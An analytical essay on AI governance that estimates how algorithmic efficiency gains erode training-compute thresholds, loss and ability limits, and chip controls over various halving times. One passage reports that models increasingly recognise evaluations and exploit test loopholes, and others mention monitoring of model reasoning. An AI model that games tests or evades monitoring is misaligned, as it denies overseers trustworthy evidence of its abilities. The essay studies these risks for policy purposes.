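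### From a data centre to a single chip

Suppose a modern AI chip performs 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak and 40% of that in practice. It performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 such chips for a month. A threshold low enough to cover a month-long run on one chip would be very hard to enforce. Without better chips, algorithms would have to become 100,000 times more efficient (5 OOM) before one chip could train, in a month, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today.

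Better chips shorten the wait because the same money buys more operations. The table uses the superforecasters' rate and Cotra's faster rate, both from the debate over Bio Anchors.

| Halving time | No better chips | Price of compute halves every 4.1 years | Price of compute halves every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 years | 2.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 months | 6.9 years | 6.3 years | 5.9 years |
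| 8 months | 11 years | 9.5 years | 8.7 years |
| 14 months | 19 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| 22 months | 30 years | 21 years | 18 years |

Chip progress shortens the wait for AI most when algorithms improve slowly. It takes 12 years off the wait if the algorithmic halving time is 22 months, but only about two months off if the halving time is 2 months. A legal threshold set in operations applies equally to old and new chips, so cheaper chips let more developers exceed it but don't help a developer stay below it. Better algorithms do help, because they need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

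All of these waits are calculated on the assumption that efficiency improves at the same rate for small runs as for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues' ablation experiments suggest that it improves more slowly for small runs. If the saving from the inventions of 2012 to 2023 rises steadily on a logarithmic scale between their estimates for 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it is about 1,300-fold at 10^21 FLOP, equivalent to a halving time of 13 months. At that rate, a developer with one chip would wait about 18 years if hardware did not improve.

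Even that may be too short, since most of the saving came from the transformer, which today's large models already use. The range of halving times for progress at fixed compute, 8 to 32 months, may be a better guide for small runs, and it gives a wait of 11 to 44 years.

Scher's estimate and this finding can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Scher's comparisons of recent models are good evidence about the fall in required compute from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, while the evidence on scale-dependence bears more on the later steps towards 10^21. Suppose, as an illustration, that the halving time starts at 3 months, so the first tenfold fall takes ten months, and that each further tenfold fall takes 50% longer than the one before. The EU's threshold would stop covering the ability just as soon as if the halving time stayed at 3 months, but the wait until a single chip was enough would grow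 from about four years to eleven.

There may also be a limit to how small a model can be and still match a larger one. At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, while 10^21 FLOP is enough for about 3 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens. The smaller model might be unable to store what the larger one learned, however good the algorithm. Developers could work around this by letting the small model look up facts or reason for longer. That extra compute would not count towards any of the four thresholds, because they cover only training.

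It is therefore much safer to conclude that today's thresholds will need revision within a few years than that anyone will soon be able to reproduce a frontier model on one chip. If chips do not improve, single-chip reproduction becomes possible in less than a decade only if the halving time stays at about 7 months or less.

### The *International AI Safety Report*'s projection

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), projects that training a model of a given ability will take 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. It also estimates that efficiency is improving by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. If this continues, the compute needed will fall by a factor of 16 to about 1,300 over the four years from the start of 2026, and by a factor of 32 to about 7,800 over the five years to the end of 2030.

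The projection therefore matches only the slower part of the report's own range. A 100-fold gain in four years is about 3.2-fold a year, while at sixfold a year developers would reach 100-fold in just over two and a half years. The projection could still be right if growth in compute slows and algorithmic progress slows with it, but then it would be a forecast of a slowdown rather than an extension of the present range.

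Among the reference values, a halving time of 14 months gives an 11-fold gain over four years and one of 8 months gives a 64-fold gain, both within the projection. A halving time of 22 months gives a gain of less than fivefold, and one of 5 months gives nearly 800-fold. A regulator who plans for a 100-fold fall in required compute could set a threshold about eight times too high if the halving time is 5 months, and far higher still if it is 2 months.

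### Moving the threshold

Lawmakers could schedule reductions in advance, but they would have to choose a halving time. Suppose they halve a threshold every 8 months for two years. If the true halving time is 5 months, the threshold ends up 3.5 times too high to cover the same ability, and if it is 2 months, the threshold ends up 512 times too high. If the true halving time is 22 months, the threshold ends up almost four times too low and applies to developers of weaker models than lawmakers intended.

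Regulators could avoid guessing by measuring each year how much compute developers need to match a chosen older model. The threshold would then lag by up to a year. That is tolerable at a halving time of 8 months, when the requirement falls 2.8-fold in a year, but not at 2 months, when it falls 64-fold. California's review could supply this measurement, but if the Legislature took another year to act on it, the requirement could fall eightfold before the threshold changed at a halving time of 8 months, and 4,096-fold at 2 months.

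Repeatedly lowering the threshold also brings in smaller developers. In 2024 the Commission estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros. Two tenfold reductions would bring the EU's threshold down to 10^23, a run costing hundreds of thousands of euros at the same prices. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, a threshold that tracks that ability would reach 10^23 in 4.4 years. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines also use 10^23 to identify a general-purpose model, so nearly every such model would then count as posing systemic risk. SB 1047 would have protected smaller developers by covering only runs that also cost more than $100 million, but such a rule exempts the cheap reproductions that better algorithms make possible.

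A threshold set relative to the largest training runs would not require an estimate of the halving time. A law could cover, for example, every run at least a tenth the size of the largest. This would suit a law about the most advanced models, provided developers disclose how much compute they use. It would suit a law about dangerous abilities even worse than a fixed threshold does, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. An ability that only the largest run has today would drop out of coverage in R/(c + a) years, where R is the threshold's margin below the largest run in orders of magnitude (OOM), and c and a are the growth in the largest run's compute and in algorithmic efficiency, in OOM per year. With a tenfold margin and compute growing fivefold a year, a halving time of 22 months gives 14 months of coverage, compared with six years under a fixed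 threshold with the same margin. A halving time of 2 months gives 5 months of coverage under the relative threshold.

### Limits on loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of such a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities to appear when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7.

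Better pre-training algorithms do not weaken a limit based on loss. A model with a loss of 0.7 has reached it whether training took 10^26 FLOP or 10^24. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from efficiency.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by listing three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, loss does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137. A regulator using loss alone would therefore rank GPT-4.5 as the most capable of the three.

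Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the number by altering the training set-up or the test format. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective or how it divides text into tokens for reasons that could be legitimate.

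Third, Kaplan argues that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. That AI could then help build more capable systems without breaking the cap.

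A loss limit would also lose its meaning over time. Ivanov found that, among open-weight models, those with the same loss improved about half as fast as the best ones. If that continues, developers under a fixed loss limit would make about one year's normal progress in two years. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models, and developers who could no longer improve pre-training might put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

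Losses are also hard to compare between companies, though this problem is easier to solve. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, as Davidmanheim points out, so its loss per token is lower. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. The companies also test on their own private code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test.

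Larsen and colleagues are more worried about algorithms that developers discover but don't use while the limit holds. Someone could steal them, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. If research continued at its old pace during a one-year pause, the unused gain would be 2.8-fold at a halving time of 8 months and 64-fold at 2 months. A loss limit can therefore delay a given ability whatever the halving time, but the size of the jump afterwards still depends on the halving time. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway because they think the time gained is worth it, and they would prefer to limit algorithmic research as well.

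### Limits on measured ability

A limit on ability itself would account for reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. EU law already partly allows this, since a model can be classed as posing systemic risk because of its measured abilities, whatever its training compute. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. Kaplan wants developers to track several measures together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, he also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

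Tests of ability have their own weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Developers cannot test a model until it exists, and regulators cannot test every small model.

Compute is still useful for deciding who has to run the tests, and the threshold for testing can be well below the level that worries lawmakers today. If every developer above 10^23 FLOP had to test for dangerous abilities, an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would remain covered for 18 years at a halving time of 22 months and 6.6 years at 8 months, but only 20 months at 2 months.

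## Whether control of large-scale computing stays useful

At all five reference halving times, governments can influence what the most advanced developers do by controlling AI chips and large data centres. This control is less durable as a way to stop an existing dangerous ability from spreading, because better algorithms will probably let small, unmonitored groups of chips train a model with that ability eventually. This could take anywhere from about a year to more than a decade, depending on the halving time. The ability can spread much sooner if someone publishes or steals a capable model.

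### Why the largest developers stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that more efficient training has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of a given ability, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the ability that developers, including the largest, can get for a given budget.

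Cheaper chips contributed to that fall as well as better algorithms, so Pilz and colleagues combine the two in one formula for a model's performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. If every developer has the same chips and algorithms, improving either function raises everyone's performance, and the developers who spend the most still have the best models. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large company reaches a new ability first. By the time the individual can afford it, the large company has developed further abilities that neither of the others can reach.

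The halving time affects how long followers take to match the leader. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's training compute and both increase their compute fivefold a year, the follower reaches each ability 1/(c + a) years after the leader. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute and no way to add more must rely on better algorithms alone, which takes 2/a years.

| Halving time | Delay with a tenth of the compute, growing as fast | Delay with a hundredth of the compute, not growing |
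|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 months | 1.1 years |
| 5 months | 8 months | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 10 months | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 13 months | 7.8 years |
| 22 months | 14 months | 12 years |

The leader keeps at least a tenfold advantage in effective compute in every row, so a government that supervises the largest developers can examine new abilities before they spread, whatever the halving time. But it has much less time to act on what it learns if algorithms improve quickly.

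Real leaders may be further ahead than this because they raise spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

The largest developers' lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so these developers have gained little from further progress and others have caught up. A lead also gives little protection where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

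Some dangerous models may never need a large training run. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a government that watched only the largest runs would miss such tools whatever the halving time.

### How far behind open models are

Models with downloadable weights (the trained parameters) offer a partial test, since anyone with suitable chips can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the leading open models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

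Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capabilities index since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Cybersecurity abilities may not spread more slowly than others. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, found the reverse for GLM-5.2, an earlier model released in June 2026. The model matched a closed model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, put the same model four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models.

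| Measurement | Overall lag | Cybersecurity lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | not measured |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 4 months | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | not measured | 4–7 months |

These lags support the performance effect, because the best closed models are still ahead even though open developers have also benefited from better algorithms. The lags also show that followers need only months to catch up with a given public model. But open developers learn from the closed models they follow, so we can't infer from the lags how quickly a follower with little compute could catch up unaided.

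They do this mainly through distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the leader when Moonshot published its weights. If a difference in compute were the only reason for that lag, the formula implies that Moonshot had almost two-thirds of the leader's training compute at a halving time of 8 months, or just over a third at 2 months. Either figure would be surprisingly high for a company that depends on renting chips abroad, so distillation probably accounts for part of its speed.

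The lag may also be longer than it looks because, as Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The measured lag also depends on which closed models are used for comparison. In the comments on *how far behind are open models*, a reader calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind one group of closed models and eight to nine months behind others that could also count as its equals.

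A developer may also hold back an ability on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and reduced it before releasing the weights. A test of the released model would overstate how far Moonshot is behind in cybersecurity.

### The US chip rule of November 2026

A new US rule may show more directly how much followers depend on large-scale computing. Chinese companies had been using American chips without importing them by renting capacity in other countries. Since 19 November, chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from using remote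 access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the limit at the capacity of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. In a year, 750 H100s could complete a training run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the European Union's threshold.

The rule is expected to delay large releases substantially. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed sources who say that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the gap between its major models could grow from the usual six months to a year or more. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

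A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, because an open model falls a day further behind every day until its developer replaces it. If every major Moonshot release started 2 months behind, a 6-month interval would give the company an average lag of 5 months, rising to 8 just before each release. With a 12-month interval, the lag would average 8 months and rise to 14. Releases from other developers would keep the lag of open models as a whole shorter than Moonshot's.

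So far, insiders have forecast this effect, but it has not been measured. The rule was a week old when they spoke, and it requires licences but does not cut off all access. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American companies had made their models harder to distil. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the US government and American AI companies tightening restrictions at the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any later delay.

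The companies are also adapting. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models and is looking for computing capacity in Europe, Constantin reports, while Z.ai has partly opened a data centre with Chinese chips. Z.ai has also released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs as well as models three or four times as large. If that is right, limits on computing are delaying Z.ai's largest model but not stopping the company from improving its algorithms.

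### How the window closes

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would also track new chips, restrict research that weakens the threshold and check one another's compliance.

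Controlling large-scale computing works only if dangerous models take more compute than the threshold allows and developers cannot train them on unmonitored chips. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions. Governments can lower the threshold for a while, but monitoring smaller groups of chips is harder and more intrusive. Barnett expects control to become infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model, if not before.

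He classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He classifies losing track of chips as difficult to reverse, because inspectors would have to find them again, and a flaw in the monitoring as reversible. A government can collect chips, but it can't make researchers around the world forget a training method.

The next table shows how long a limit on unmonitored chips might last. It assumes that a dangerous ability first appears in a training run of 10^27 FLOP and that an unmonitored group of H100-class chips can run for a year. A thousand such chips would perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so algorithms would have to improve by 1.9 OOM before the group could train a model with that ability. Ten chips would need an improvement of 3.9 OOM.

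| Halving time | Until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 10 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| 8 months | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 14 months | 7.4 years | 15 years |
| 22 months | 12 years | 24 years |

Control of large-scale computing eventually stops being useful at every reference value of the halving time. If the halving time is 22 months, monitoring every group of more than 10 chips, instead of every group of more than 1,000, keeps control useful for 12 more years. If the halving time is 2 months, when governments most need the extra time, the stricter monitoring adds only about a year.

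Control of large-scale computing would stay useful for longer if algorithmic improvements saved less compute in small runs, as the evidence on scale-dependence suggests. At a halving time of 32 months, the slow end of the range for fixed compute, the wait would be 17 years for a thousand chips and 35 years for ten. A limit on total efficiency gains could keep control useful permanently. If algorithms could improve by only another factor of 100, ten chips would never be enough, though a thousand eventually would be.

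Distributed training could close it sooner. If developers learned to combine many small groups of chips efficiently over the internet, each group could stay below the monitoring limit while the whole run exceeded the threshold. The table also assumes that nobody can copy the original model, which may be its least realistic assumption.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but *The Closing Window* notes that a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and developers have no known way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent anyone from training such a model. Once AI can automate AI research, a copy running on a few chips might also speed up algorithmic progress and shorten the window further.

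Published weights already spread some hazardous abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. In 2025 it had also found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Unless governments also restrict what the largest developers publish, control of training compute offers only months of protection, even at a halving time of 22 months.

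Barnett advises governments to act early because they won't see a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or, until a model is trained, what it will be able to do. He recommends immediate steps that stop short of restraining AI: tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing reliable monitoring, reporting AI capabilities to governments and starting talks between the United States and China.

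The range of halving times strengthens Barnett's argument for haste but doesn't settle it. If governments needed three years to set up monitoring, they would be too late to impose the thousand-chip limit at halving times of 2 and 5 months, but in time at the other three values. Preparing late would fail outright if progress turned out to be fast, while preparing early has a drawback if progress turns out to be slow, though Barnett thinks it is relatively small. Governments certain they will never want to restrain AI have less reason to accept even that small drawback.

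### Whether limits on compute slow algorithmic progress

The table also assumes that algorithms keep improving while governments restrict computing. But researchers need chips for experiments, so a strict enough limit might lengthen the halving time and keep control of computing useful for longer.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this with 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each improvement, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and estimated the combined speed of the chips used. He then counted how many improvements would have fitted within various compute limits.

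The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. ZeRO, a method for dividing a large model's training among many chips, took almost no FLOP but far more hardware, the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A quarter of the improvements used negligible FLOP, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking them did not require a full training run.

Limiting researchers to either eight H100s or the number of operations used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 algorithmic innovations Barnett examined. Barnett concludes that only very tight limits would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

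Other researchers, including Whitfill and colleagues, think experiments are the bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a thirtyfold cut in compute would reduce research to 22% of its old pace. If so, a halving time of 8 months would lengthen to 36 months, and the wait until a thousand chips were enough would grow from 4.3 years to 19. With an initial halving time of 2 months, the wait would grow from 1.1 years to almost five.

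These views differ greatly on how much severe limits would slow a company. If the loss continued at the rate Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, a company cut from 100,000 chips to eight would work at less than 2% of its old pace. Barnett's count suggests it would work at about half its old pace, if all the improvements were equally valuable.

The count probably understates the effect of a limit. It includes only published experiments, and leaves out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed an idea worked at large scale. It also excludes post-training and the secret methods of closed developers, who have the most chips. Among improvements that used a meaningful number of FLOP, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median improvement will need about 1,000 H100s, so an eight-chip limit would block a far larger share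 of new ideas than it would have in the past.

On the other hand, researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it. With less, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need little compute to test. The count also gives every improvement equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the measured gain to the transformer, which would have fitted within either limit.

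Both views can be partly right, because small groups of researchers can still find important ideas with little compute, while limits on compute would greatly slow a large company that tests thousands of ideas at scale. Moderate limits would probably slow progress somewhat, and by more as experiments become larger. Keeping the halving time near the slow end of the range would also require restrictions on research itself, and AI systems that can do research would make those restrictions harder to enforce.

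### How long each kind of control lasts

Control over the frontier lasts as long as new abilities first appear in the largest training runs and only a few companies can afford those runs. Neither condition depends much on the halving time. Even with a halving time of one month, the fast end of the range for late 2026, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about three months behind. The supply of chips matters more than the halving time. According to *The Closing Window*, a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a new way of making them would probably take decades to mature.

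Controlling computing only delays the spread of an existing ability. In the examples above, the delay is about 1 to 24 years if nobody releases or steals the model, and otherwise it may be only months. Control retains some value even after the ability spreads because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, the number of chips also limits how many copies of a model someone can run. A criminal group with ten chips could use a dangerous model, but on a much smaller scale than a company with 100,000.

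The delay is useful if people use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and using the most advanced models to find security flaws before people can exploit them with weaker models. With a halving time of 14 or 22 months, a government that needed a year to put such defences in place would finish before a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could reproduce the ability. With a halving time of 2, 5 or 8 months, it would not finish in time.
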